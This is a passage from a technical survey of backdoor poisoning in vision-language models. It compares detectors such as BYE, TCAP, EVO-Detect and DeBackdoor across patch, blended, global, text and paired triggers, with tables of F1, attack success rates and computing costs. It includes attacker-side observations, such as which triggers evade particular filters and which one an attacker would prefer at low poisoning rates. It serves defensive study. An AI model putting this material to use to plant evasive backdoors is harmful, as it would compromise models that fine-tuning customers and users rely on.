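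This is a pessimistic estimate, because a model can recognise a large black square from one corner or edge. If attention concentrates there, entropy stays low however large the square is. A patch that can be identified only from all its parts, such as a particular photograph, would be more likely to spread attention.

A patch smaller than one cell could bring the entropy close to zero, which should make it very easy to detect. But the model must first learn to respond to it. In *BackdoorVLM*, with about 1% of the data poisoned, a small patch never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer, and it made Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, refuse only 5.2% of the time. Blend and ImgTrojan, which alter a large area, did much better. ImgTrojan replaces the whole image with a chosen picture, and it made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 99.9% of the time. The benchmark suggests that models associate large changes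 with the attacker's output more easily, although SIG's stripes also cover the whole image and did poorly. An attacker who can poison only a few samples may therefore prefer a large trigger, and BYE has no results on large patches.

SentiNet reaches its limit at patches that cover about 35% of the image. TCAP and CleanSight should be less sensitive to size. Their formulas add up the attention on all the visual tokens, so 60% of a head's attention counts the same whether it falls on four tokens or on 144. The formulas don't show whether a large patch attracts as much attention as a small one, so that would still have to be tested.

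### Spread over the whole image

Liu and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why BYE should work for patches but not for global triggers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention that the image receives, $T$ the number of visual tokens and $n$ the number that carry the trigger. The model is assumed to attend only to the trigger when it looks at the image. Entropy is then highest if the $n$ tokens share the attention equally, with a weight of $\alpha/n$ each:

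$$H \le -\,n\cdot\frac{\alpha}{n}\ln\frac{\alpha}{n} = \alpha\ln\frac{n}{\alpha}$$

A patch covers only a few tokens, so $n$ is small. A global trigger covers all of them, so $n = T$. The two limits are

$$H_{\text{patch}} \lesssim \alpha\ln\frac{n}{\alpha}, \qquad H_{\text{global}} \le \alpha\ln\frac{T}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the image receives 30% of the attention. For a patch on four of 576 tokens, entropy can't exceed $0.3\ln(4/0.3)$, or about 0.78. For a global trigger, the limit is $0.3\ln(576/0.3)$, or about 2.27. If attention on a clean image were spread evenly over 200 tokens, its entropy would be about 1.95. Entropy for the patch would therefore be well below that of the clean image, while entropy for the global trigger could be higher or lower.

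If the image's attention is rescaled to add up to one, as Rong and colleagues probably did, the same kind of limits apply, but their values become $\ln 4 = 1.39$ and $\ln 576 = 6.36$.

The second limit applies to every image, with or without a trigger, so it shows only that nothing forces entropy down, not that a global trigger raises it. To argue that entropy stays high, Liu and colleagues also assume that a model must gather evidence from the whole image to recognise a blended image.

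*BackdoorVLM* gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It used Grad-CAM to make heatmaps of LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder for two pictures, each tested with a patch trigger and a blended trigger. The heatmaps were sharply concentrated for the patch and more spread out for the blended trigger, which agrees with the calculation. But *BackdoorVLM* interprets them to mean that the model can activate the backdoor after detecting only part of the blended picture. If 20 tokens were enough, the entropy in the example above could be as low as 1.26, and BYE might detect it. Two pictures are too few to settle the matter, especially as the heatmaps come from the vision encoder, while BYE measures attention in the language model.

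### BYE and TCAP on the same triggers

Liu and colleagues ran BYE and their own TCAP on ScienceQA with one patch and four global triggers. Each cell in the table gives BYE's F1, then TCAP's.

| Model | Patch | Blend | SIG | WaNet | FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 97.87 / 100.00 | 0.00 / 98.34 | 9.94 / 92.11 | 4.01 / 99.20 | 9.58 / 85.24 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.71 / 99.92 | 2.82 / 98.85 | 7.72 / 89.74 | 8.44 / 81.64 | 9.20 / 88.23 |
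| Qwen3-VL | 25.05 / 96.43 | 15.88 / 95.04 | 9.80 / 86.81 | 16.64 / 93.41 | 17.30 / 82.93 |

For every global trigger, BYE scored lower than the 18 it would have got by flagging every sample. On InternVL2.5, it detected the patch almost perfectly but flagged no samples with the blended picture.

TCAP's weakest result was for WaNet on LLaVA-NeXT, where it missed about 185 of the 622 warped images. The missed images would make up roughly 3% of the remaining data. The comparison does not include attack success rates after retraining, so it is unclear whether they are enough to plant the backdoor.

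For Blend, Liu and colleagues also retrained the models on five datasets: ScienceQA, PhD, DocVQA (questions about scanned documents), Recap-COCO (photographs with detailed captions) and SEED-Bench (general multiple-choice questions about images). Without a defence, ASR was between 85% and 100%. The table gives the ASR after filtering with BYE, followed by the ASR after filtering with TCAP.

| Model | ScienceQA | PhD | DocVQA | Recap-COCO | SEED-Bench |
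|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 91.42 / 0.15 | 14.40 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 2.84 | 54.13 / 0.17 | 63.57 / 0.03 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 100.00 / 0.05 | 100.00 / 0.67 | 100.00 / 2.56 | 94.13 / 3.40 | 95.37 / 6.17 |
| Qwen3-VL | 72.43 / 15.62 | 64.37 / 0.00 | 67.26 / 0.33 | 87.40 / 0.00 | 47.07 / 0.37 |

On InternVL2.5 with PhD, BYE reduced the ASR from 85.33% to 14.40%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.00% to 82.37%. BYE must have removed many of the poisoned samples, so a blended picture can sometimes lower entropy. On DocVQA with the same model, BYE left the ASR at 100% and cut the clean score from 57.17 to 13.84, presumably because it deleted mostly clean documents. The same trigger apparently lowered entropy on PhD and raised it on DocVQA.

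Liu and colleagues designed TCAP and chose its settings on data they had poisoned themselves, so the comparison favours it over BYE. This advantage is unlikely to explain gaps this large, especially since their version of BYE matched the original result for a patch trigger on InternVL2.5.

### Is the signal at fault, or the missing reference?

BYE might fail on global triggers because image entropy contains no information about them, or because BYE has no clean reference for which entropy values are normal. Precision helps distinguish these explanations. If 10% of the data is poisoned, a detector that flags samples at random has a precision of about 10%.

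On Qwen3-VL, BYE's precision was 9.30% for Blend, 9.67% for WaNet and 10.11% for FTrojan. It flagged around 60% of the dataset in each case and did no better than chance. Entropy doesn't seem to separate poisoned samples from clean ones here, at least after BYE averages it over heads and layers. A clean reference would not help much if both kinds of sample have the same entropy.

On LLaVA-NeXT with Blend, entropy separated the clean and poisoned samples very well, but BYE deleted nearly all the clean samples and kept most of the poisoned ones. If BYE had flagged the high-entropy group instead, its F1 would have risen from 2.82 to about 91, and from 8.44 to about 70 for WaNet on the same model.

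BYE failed here because it assumes that poison always lowers entropy, not because it lacked clean reference data. A few clean images would have revealed the mistake, but so would TCAP's rule of treating the smaller group as poisoned, which needs no reference.

A clean reference can still make entropy more useful. Ge and colleagues' detector, EntropyScan, compares entropy with such a reference and counts shifts in either direction. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 for EntropyScan on Blend, but only 0.55 on TrojVLM and 0.57 on VLOOD.

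TCAP shows that a detector can find global triggers without clean images if it measures something other than the spread of attention within the image. CleanSight, whose score also ignores where attention falls in the image, does well against Blend and WaNet too, but it uses clean images.

References may also need to be cleaner for some triggers than for others. Huang and colleagues added poisoned samples to the reference set of their detector, EVO-Detect. With up to 5% contamination, detection of patches and text triggers remained stable, while detection of blended pictures gradually got worse. A faint trigger such as a blended picture probably shifts the measurements less, so a few poisoned reference samples are enough to hide it.

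### A second rival's comparison

Huang and colleagues ran SentiNet, BYE, TCAP and EVO-Detect on the same vision-language models, providing the direct comparison with SentiNet that the BYE study lacked. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on ScienceQA after filtering and retraining. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 89.6%.

| Trigger | Model | SentiNet | BYE | TCAP | EVO-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
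| Patch | Qwen3-VL | 44.4 | 41.8 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Patch | InternVL2.5 | 32.0 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| Blend | Qwen3-VL | 23.3 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Blend | InternVL2.5 | 29.1 | 82.2 | 41.1 | 1.0 |
| WaNet | Qwen3-VL | 52.2 | 30.0 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | InternVL2.5 | 41.0 | 80.0 | 58.3 | 2.0 |

SentiNet appears to beat BYE in four of the six rows, but the figures for BYE are doubtful. With a patch on InternVL2.5, BYE left an ASR of 83.5%, whereas Rong and colleagues had reported 8.97% for the same kind of trigger, model and dataset. Liu and colleagues independently found that BYE works in this setting, with an F1 of 97.87, so the team that measured 83.5% probably used a different version or set-up.

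SentiNet's low ASRs are also weak evidence that it finds triggers. Its ASR for Blend on Qwen3-VL was 23.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 40.0%. The ASR was even lower for triggers in the question, between 0% and 12%, although SentiNet searches the image and can't locate a phrase in the text. Clean accuracy in those tests fell to between 55.6% and 70.0%, from at least 86.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to coarse masking. This probably explains the low ASR too, since a badly damaged model also fails to produce the attacker's answer.

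The ASR for visual triggers, averaged over four datasets and both models, was 63.1% with SentiNet, 69.7% with BYE, 36.0% with TCAP and 2.2% with EVO-Detect. Both teams therefore found TCAP better than BYE, but they disagree about how well it handles global triggers. Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 93.41 for WaNet on Qwen3-VL, which is hard to reconcile with an ASR of 81.1% after filtering. To settle this, an independent team would need to run the published code of all three methods on the same poisoned files.

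### Differences among global triggers

Global triggers have little in common except that they cover the whole image. At the 1% poisoning rate in *BackdoorVLM*, the blended picture almost always made LLaVA-1.5 refuse, but SIG's stripes never did. On Qwen2.5-VL, the blended picture caused refusals 64.3% of the time and SIG's stripes 14.0%. *BackdoorVLM* attributes SIG's weakness to the models' resistance to triggers built from regular waves.

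How much a detection score matters depends on how many poisoned samples the trigger needs. SIG and FTrojan were generally harder for TCAP to detect than Blend, but SIG's stripes fail at 1% poisoning, so the filter can miss more poisoned samples before the attack works. An attacker who knew both sets of results would probably prefer Blend. Liu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate only for the patch and SIG, so they have no TCAP results for Blend at the low rates where Blend has its greatest advantage over a patch.

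*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training-time defence that does not try to detect poisoned samples. It alters a random patch covering 1% to 5% of each training image and penalises the model for giving nearly the same output before and after the change. A backdoored model tends to repeat the attacker's answer whatever happens to the image outside the trigger, so the penalty should fall mainly on poisoned samples.

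On OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model that wrote captions in these tests, the undefended ASR was at least 96.7%. The defence left the following:

| Trigger | ASR after defence |
|---|---|
| Blended picture | 58.6% |
| Patch | 48.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 45.8% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 38.7% |
| Both an image trigger and a text trigger | 30.7% |
| Pattern that changes with each image | 27.1% |

The blended picture was also the hardest trigger to suppress on the two other models and on a second dataset. Its spread alone doesn't seem to explain this. Altering 5% of an image leaves most of a blended picture intact, but the warp and the low-frequency pattern also cover the whole image, and both were easier to suppress than the patch. How strongly a trigger changes the image may matter as much as how much of the image it covers.

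Fang and colleagues' method suppressed the pattern that changed with each image most easily, whereas triggers of that kind were the hardest for TRIM. TRIM looks for one region whose removal changes the prediction, while Fang and colleagues weaken the learned link between the trigger and the prediction. A trigger that is difficult for one method can therefore be relatively easy for another.

### Triggers that need both image and text

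An attacker can train a backdoor to respond only when a visual trigger and a text trigger appear together. This should make detection harder, because neither trigger is meant to work alone, but the model may learn to respond to just one of them. *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA-1.5 with a patch and a trigger word together, then tested them separately. For the refusal backdoor, the word alone worked every time and the patch alone never did. A detector that found samples containing both triggers might therefore have detected only the word.

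Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models to answer normally when only one of the triggers was present. With these models, the average ASR was 71.8% after TCAP, 81.3% after BYE and 5.2% after EVO-Detect. EVO-Detect scored samples with only one trigger almost the same as clean ones, which suggests that it was responding to the combination.

EVO-Detect can look for combinations because it runs the model three times for each generated token: with the full input, with the text alone and with the image alone. It then compares the three sets of probabilities for the next token. One of its measures is

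$$i = \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{full}}, p_{\text{text}}) + \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{full}}, p_{\text{image}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{text}}, p_{\text{image}}),$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Suppose a paired trigger makes the model write "Backdoor", while either half alone produces an ordinary answer. The first two distances might then be 0.8 each and the third 0.3, so $i$ is 1.3. For a clean sample, the distances might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so $i$ is only 0.3. The measure is high when the full input produces something that neither part would produce alone.

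### Meaning

Rong and colleagues claim that BYE can detect triggers with different meanings, but they tested only a black square and a checkerboard. Liu and colleagues tested five added visual patterns and two kinds of text trigger. Huang and colleagues tested three visual patterns, two text triggers and the paired trigger. None of these studies used an unaltered natural object as the trigger.

Results on patches are a poor guide to how well detection works on natural objects. Suppose an attacker relabels every training image that contains an umbrella. In many photographs the umbrella would cover far more than four visual tokens. If it covered 100 and all the model's attention were spread evenly over them, the entropy would be 4.61, which may well be normal for clean images. Even a small umbrella would be hard to judge, because a harmless question about its colour should also draw attention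 to it, and an entropy score can't show whether the question or the backdoor caused that attention.

TCAP and CleanSight may have an advantage, since neither requires the trigger to be small. If TCAP's attention heads react to the attacker's output rather than to the trigger, the trigger's meaning might not matter. But an attacker who uses a natural object as the trigger would probably also choose a believable answer instead of "Backdoor Attack!", which would leave the heads no conspicuous output to react to.

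Chou and colleagues came fairly close to such a test with the yellow flower on a stop sign. A flower is a recognisable object, but the attacker had added it in a fixed place, so it still behaved like a patch. SentiNet's paste test might detect a real object that triggers the backdoor in any scene, but it would also flag some harmless objects, such as a large picture of a toaster.

EntropyScan has the closest result among the attention-based detectors. Ge and colleagues tested it on attacks including ShadowCast, which *BackdoorVLM* classes as concept substitution, meaning that the model mistakes one concept for another. The attacker makes nearly invisible changes to the training images, and an ordinary picture of the concept then triggers the mistake. EntropyScan detected 87.5% of the affected models in one version of the attack. It examines a trained model on clean photographs, so this result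 doesn't show that a filter could find the poisoned training samples.

*BackdoorVLM* covers BadVLMDriver, an attack that uses physical objects against driving models, in its survey of earlier work but does not include it among the benchmark's 12 attacks. The November 2025 version also lists the lack of support for detecting poisoned data as a limitation.

A trigger can also be a relationship between the image and the text. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a mismatch between the two as its trigger, such as a picture of a red apple with a question about a green one. The attacker can create the mismatch by editing the image or adding misleading words, and needs access only to part of the training data. The paper also describes mismatches that could arise during use, when someone misidentifies an object or leaves an umbrella in a kitchen,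 or when an attacker puts a colour-shifting filter on a robot's camera. In the first two cases, a user could set off the backdoor by accident.

Neither the apple picture nor the question is suspicious by itself. BYE has no unusual region to find, because the model has to look at the apple whether or not its colour matches the question. The mismatch might shift attention between the image and the question, but TCAP could miss this because it scores only the share of attention that goes to the instructions. CleanSight measures the balance of attention between the image and the question, so it might detect the shift, but users' honest mistakes could produce a similar one. EVO-Detect's combination measure looks better suited, since removing either the image or the question also removes the mismatch. These predictions are based on how the detectors work, and the detectors' main experiments don't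 test them.

A useful experiment would compare matching image-question pairs, mismatched pairs with the attacker's answer, and mismatched pairs with an honest answer. Without the last group, a detector could score well just by flagging questions that do not fit their images.

The table shows results for detectors that judge individual inputs or training samples. "Caught" is the share of triggered inputs or samples that the detector flagged, and ASR is the attack success rate after the defence, in per cent. The measures differ between detectors, so the results can't be used to rank them. A dash marks a trigger that a detector's main experiments did not include.

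| Trigger | SentiNet | BYE | TCAP | CleanSight | EVO-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 85.0–99.2% caught | F1 87–99.6 on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5; 7–25 on newer models | F1 96–100 | ASR at most 4.74 | ASR 2.0 |
| Moved or multiple patches | 98.5–99.2% caught (adversarial patches only) | F1 93 for moved patches, 83 for scattered ones | – | – | – |
| Large patch | Can fail above about 35% of the image (adversarial patches only) | – | – | – | – |
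| Global trigger | About 2% caught on CIFAR-10 | F1 0–17 | F1 82–99; ASR 41–81 in a rival's test | ASR at most 4.74 | ASR 0–2 |
| Text trigger | ASR 0–12, with heavy loss of accuracy | ASR 68–88 | F1 88–100; ASR 19–98 in a rival's test | – | ASR 11–17 |
| Image and text triggers together | ASR 39–52 | ASR 63–83 | ASR 69–85 | – | ASR 9–14 |
| Unaltered natural object | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mismatch between image and text | – | – | – | – | – |

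## What self-contained detection costs in computing, model access and lost data

A fine-tuning provider that runs BYE or TCAP needs no trusted images, but it has to train the customer's model twice, first on all the suspect data and then on the data that remains after filtering.

### What "gradient-free" saves

On ScienceQA, BYE first trains for three epochs on 6,218 samples. The filter then deletes about 596 of them, and the second training runs for three epochs on the remaining 5,622. Each epoch needs one backward pass per sample, for a total of about 35,500. The detection step between the two trainings needs 6,218 forward passes and no backward passes.

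Rong and colleagues call the BYE pipeline "gradient-free, reference-free, and fully automated". Being gradient-free saves BYE the one extra backward pass per sample that a saliency map would need. A backward pass takes roughly as much computing as one or two forward passes, so computing gradients for every sample would add only about a tenth to BYE's total computing. The saving matters more for CleanSight and EntropyScan, which examine an already trained model.

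The provider would have trained the model once anyway, so the filter adds a forward pass over the data and a second training, which nearly doubles the computation. TCAP needs more computation in absolute terms because Liu and colleagues make five passes over the data in each training. Neither team reports whether a shorter first training would be enough. It might be, since the CLIP-guided defence relies on image classifiers learning a trigger within a few passes.

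Neither team gives running times, so the only direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who measured roughly two seconds per sample for both filters.

### Running times of other approaches

Checking a single image takes from a few milliseconds with STRIP to about five seconds with SentiNet. EntropyScan's 4.37 seconds may be the time for one photograph rather than a whole model, because Ge and colleagues label their timing table "per Sample". If that heading is right, EntropyScan needs nearly 15 minutes to run its 200 photographs through one model.

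Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, use gradients far more heavily. They repair a backdoored CLIP model with 20,000 clean images and don't try to work out what the trigger was. For each image $x$, they search for a faint change $\delta$ that moves the model's internal representation $f$ as far as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\Big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

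Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The limit of 8/255 restricts the change in each colour value to about 3% of its full range. A parallel search optimises a 32-by-32-pixel patch for the same objective, and each search takes six gradient steps. Training then moves the two displaced representations back towards the original while keeping clean images matched to their captions.

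Both searches are necessary. Without the patch search, BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised patch, still succeeded 99.84% of the time. Without the image-wide search, BadVision, an attack with a faint global trigger, succeeded 36.63% of the time.

Wang and colleagues timed GARD and three earlier repair methods on a single RTX 4090. The last column gives the range of attack success rates after repair, across six attacks on one version of CLIP.

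| Method | Clean images | Minutes | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 20,000 | 42.5 | 0.01–0.88% |
| InverTune | 50,000 | 93.1 | 0.49–55.70% |
| PAR | 500,000 | 148.4 | 0.07–43.16% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 | 215.4 | 0.04–77.48% |

GARD is faster than CleanCLIP only because it uses less data. Both make ten passes, which works out to about 13 milliseconds per image per pass for GARD and less than 3 for CleanCLIP. With 20,000 images, CleanCLIP would probably finish in about nine minutes, but when Wang and colleagues ran it on that set, the BadNet patch still worked 99.79% of the time.

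The 42.5 minutes also don't include collecting the images. One triggered image with the attacker's label in the clean set raised BadCLIP's remaining ASR from 0.82% to 19.03%, and two raised it to 68.68%. Checking 20,000 images at five seconds each would take about 28 hours, and the checker could make almost no mistakes. A smaller set would be easier to check, but with 1,000 images BadVision still succeeded 87.59% of the time.

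These times can't be used to rank the approaches. BYE and TCAP were built for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and CLIP has a small fraction of that number. Rong and colleagues trained their models on four RTX 4090s, while Liu and colleagues used four A100s. GARD also does a different job, because it repairs a model without establishing whether anyone had attacked it.

### Reading the attention weights

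An attention weight is an intermediate result. A head computes a query vector $q$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ in the sequence so far, and the weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and passes on only the average. Different weights can produce the same average, and many more layers may follow, so nobody can work back from the model's answer to the weights. BYE, TCAP, CleanSight and EntropyScan therefore all need white-box access, meaning that the defender can read the model's internals.

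Storage depends on how soon the program condenses the weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. If the instructions and question take up 100 tokens, the sequence has 676, and each head's full table has 676 rows and 676 columns. At two bytes per number, the ScienceQA training set would need the following:

| What the provider keeps | Numbers per sample | Storage for 6,218 samples |
|---|---|---|
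| Full table for every head | 468 million | 5.8 terabytes |
| BYE's image maps, one per layer | 18,432 | 229 megabytes |
| TCAP's three sums for every head | 3,072 | 38 megabytes |
| BYE's entropies, one per layer | 32 | 0.4 megabytes |

Disk space is therefore not a problem if the program condenses each sample's weights immediately, but working memory can be. Software that returns all the tables together needs about 0.9 gigabytes of memory for one sample, and this amount grows with the square of the sequence length. At 3,000 tokens, which some models reach with detailed images, it is about 18 gigabytes.

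Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, doesn't build the full tables of attention weights. It processes the keys in blocks, keeps running totals of the softmax denominator and the weighted sum of the values, and discards each block's weights after using them. The head's output is the same, but there is no table to return, so a provider that needs the weights may have to switch to slower code.

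The detectors need the row for only one token at a time, so a programmer can avoid this problem. They can run the fast code, save that token's query in each layer and multiply it by the keys, which the model normally stores anyway to generate later words. For the sequence above, this takes 676 products per head instead of about 457,000.

### Working from outputs alone

STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities, and ZIP repairs the image before the model receives it. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) checks finished models for backdoors with similarly limited access. It assumes the developer can run the classifier but not inspect it, and has a few clean images but no training data.

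DeBackdoor searches for a trigger that works. The developer chooses a template, such as a patch, a blend or a warp, and a class that the attacker might have targeted. The program starts with a random trigger, adds it to 32 clean images and scores the result. It then makes a small change to the trigger, such as altering one pixel or moving the patch, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a weak trigger that no small change would improve.

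Plain ASR would be a poor score here. With 32 images it moves in jumps of about three percentage points, so most small improvements would leave it unchanged. Popovic and colleagues use a smooth version:

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}},\qquad \delta(x)=\sigma_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}\sigma_i(x')$$

Here $b$ is the number of images, $x'$ is an image with the candidate trigger, $\sigma_i$ is the model's output for class $i$, $t$ is the suspected target and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the score changes. The score rises as the target class's output increases relative to the highest output among the other classes, even before any prediction changes. A final score above 95% counts as a backdoor.

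The published settings don't quite fit this formula. If $\sigma$ is a probability and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the score can't exceed 0.65, yet Popovic and colleagues report scores of up to 99.9%. Their program probably uses the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A developer who receives only probabilities can recover the differences between raw scores by taking logarithms. But if a service returns only the winning label, the developer can't compute the smooth score.

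In a public collection of 2,000 models, DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones for blended triggers, and for patch triggers on three of the four datasets. On handwritten digits, AUROC for patches fell to 0.9, because a patch of 10 by 10 pixels can alter the digit in an image only 28 pixels wide. DeBackdoor also detected every backdoored model, with no false alarms, in a test where the trigger was a green meadow behind a ram. None of its main templates matches a meadow, so the search presumably found another pattern with the same effect.

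Searching for a trigger without gradients takes many forward passes. With 10,000 steps and 32 images, DeBackdoor runs at least 320,000 classifications for each class it checks. This took about a minute per class on one V100, so checking all 43 classes of German traffic signs for a patch would take about 43 minutes. If a vision-language model needed a tenth of a second per pass, the same search would take nine hours for a single target answer. A model that writes free text also has no short list of target answers to try.

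Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software because it may miss a type of trigger that nobody has written a template for. Both the templates and the 32 clean images are outside help.

### One live input or a finished model

BYE and TCAP need a whole dataset to fit their curves, and Rong and colleagues leave online use of BYE to later work.

To screen live inputs with the fitted curves, a provider would have to save the curves, keep the backdoored model running beside the retrained one, and pass every input through both. The curves describe the model from the first training, which contains the backdoor. The retrained model should no longer react to the trigger, so the filter would find little in its attention. Running both models might be worthwhile for tracing who is still sending triggers, but it adds no protection if the second training has already removed the backdoor.

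These filters suit a fine-tuning service because it already has training hardware and a slow filter does not delay the deployed model's answers.

Someone who downloads a finished model has no suspect dataset to filter. They could skip the first training, because any backdoor would already be in the model, and run the filter on inputs collected during use. However, the model would already have answered those inputs. EntropyScan suits this user better if the official model is available, and HTell or DeBackdoor would suit a user with an ordinary classifier.

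### Good samples lost and bad ones kept

Precision and recall determine how much of a dataset survives. If a share $r$ of the samples is poisoned, a filter with precision $P$ and recall $R$ removes this share of the whole set:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{rR}{P}$$

Rong and colleagues tested BYE with LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 Flickr30k samples, 1,000 of them poisoned. Recall was 80.30%, so BYE found 803 poisoned samples and missed 197. Precision was 95.82%, so it removed $803/0.9582 \approx 838$ samples, 35 of them clean. The table compares this with two of the tests of BYE that Liu and colleagues ran on Qwen3-VL, both with ScienceQA.

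| | LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k, patch | Qwen3-VL, ScienceQA, patch | Qwen3-VL, ScienceQA, Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.82% | 14.53% | 9.30% |
| Recall | 80.30% | 99.87% | 54.18% |
| Samples removed | 838 (8%) | 4,275 (69%) | 3,624 (58%) |
| Clean samples removed | 35 | 3,654 | 3,287 |
| Poisoned samples left | 197 | 1 | 285 |
| Poison in the remaining data | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11.0% |

The two Qwen3-VL tests had similarly poor F1 scores, 25 and 16, but very different outcomes. With the patch, the backdoor would probably not survive, but the customer would get a model trained on only 1,942 of the 5,596 clean samples. With Blend, the remaining data had a slightly higher share of poisoned samples than the original set.

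Losing this much data can reduce accuracy. In the Blend test, accuracy on clean questions fell from 96.58% without a defence to 87.70% after BYE. Deleting a random fifth of the data lowered it only to 95.39%.

A limit on the share of data a filter may delete would stop both Qwen3-VL runs but not the Flickr30k run. There the filter removed 8%, an unremarkable share that doesn't reveal the 197 poisoned samples still in the data.

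*BYORn* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that keeps suspicious samples instead of deleting them, but replaces their answers with ones the model generates. It treats an answer as suspicious if the pretrained model rates it as implausible for the image and question. A clean sample flagged by mistake therefore still contributes its image and question, and perhaps a correct answer. The method should easily detect a planted answer such as "Backdoor Attack!", but a wrong letter in a multiple-choice test might be plausible enough to go unflagged.

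The table below lists what each method needs besides the suspect model. "Gradients" means gradients used to find or imitate a trigger, and "retraining" means any training of the suspect model as part of the defence. A dash means the method does not need that resource. The clean-image counts come from the main tests.

| Method | Clean images | Clean model | Gradients | External module | Batch of suspect data | White-box access | Retraining |
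|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 100 | – | Yes | Region proposer | – | Yes | – |
| Februus | Yes | – | Yes | Repair network | – | Yes | – |
| STRIP | 100 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ZIP | – | – | – | Diffusion model | – | – | – |
| CleanSight | 200 | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| EntropyScan | 200 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| CLIP-guided defence | – | – | – | CLIP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
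| HTell | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| DeBackdoor | 32 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GARD | 20,000 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| BYE | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Before and after filtering |
| TCAP | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Before and after filtering |
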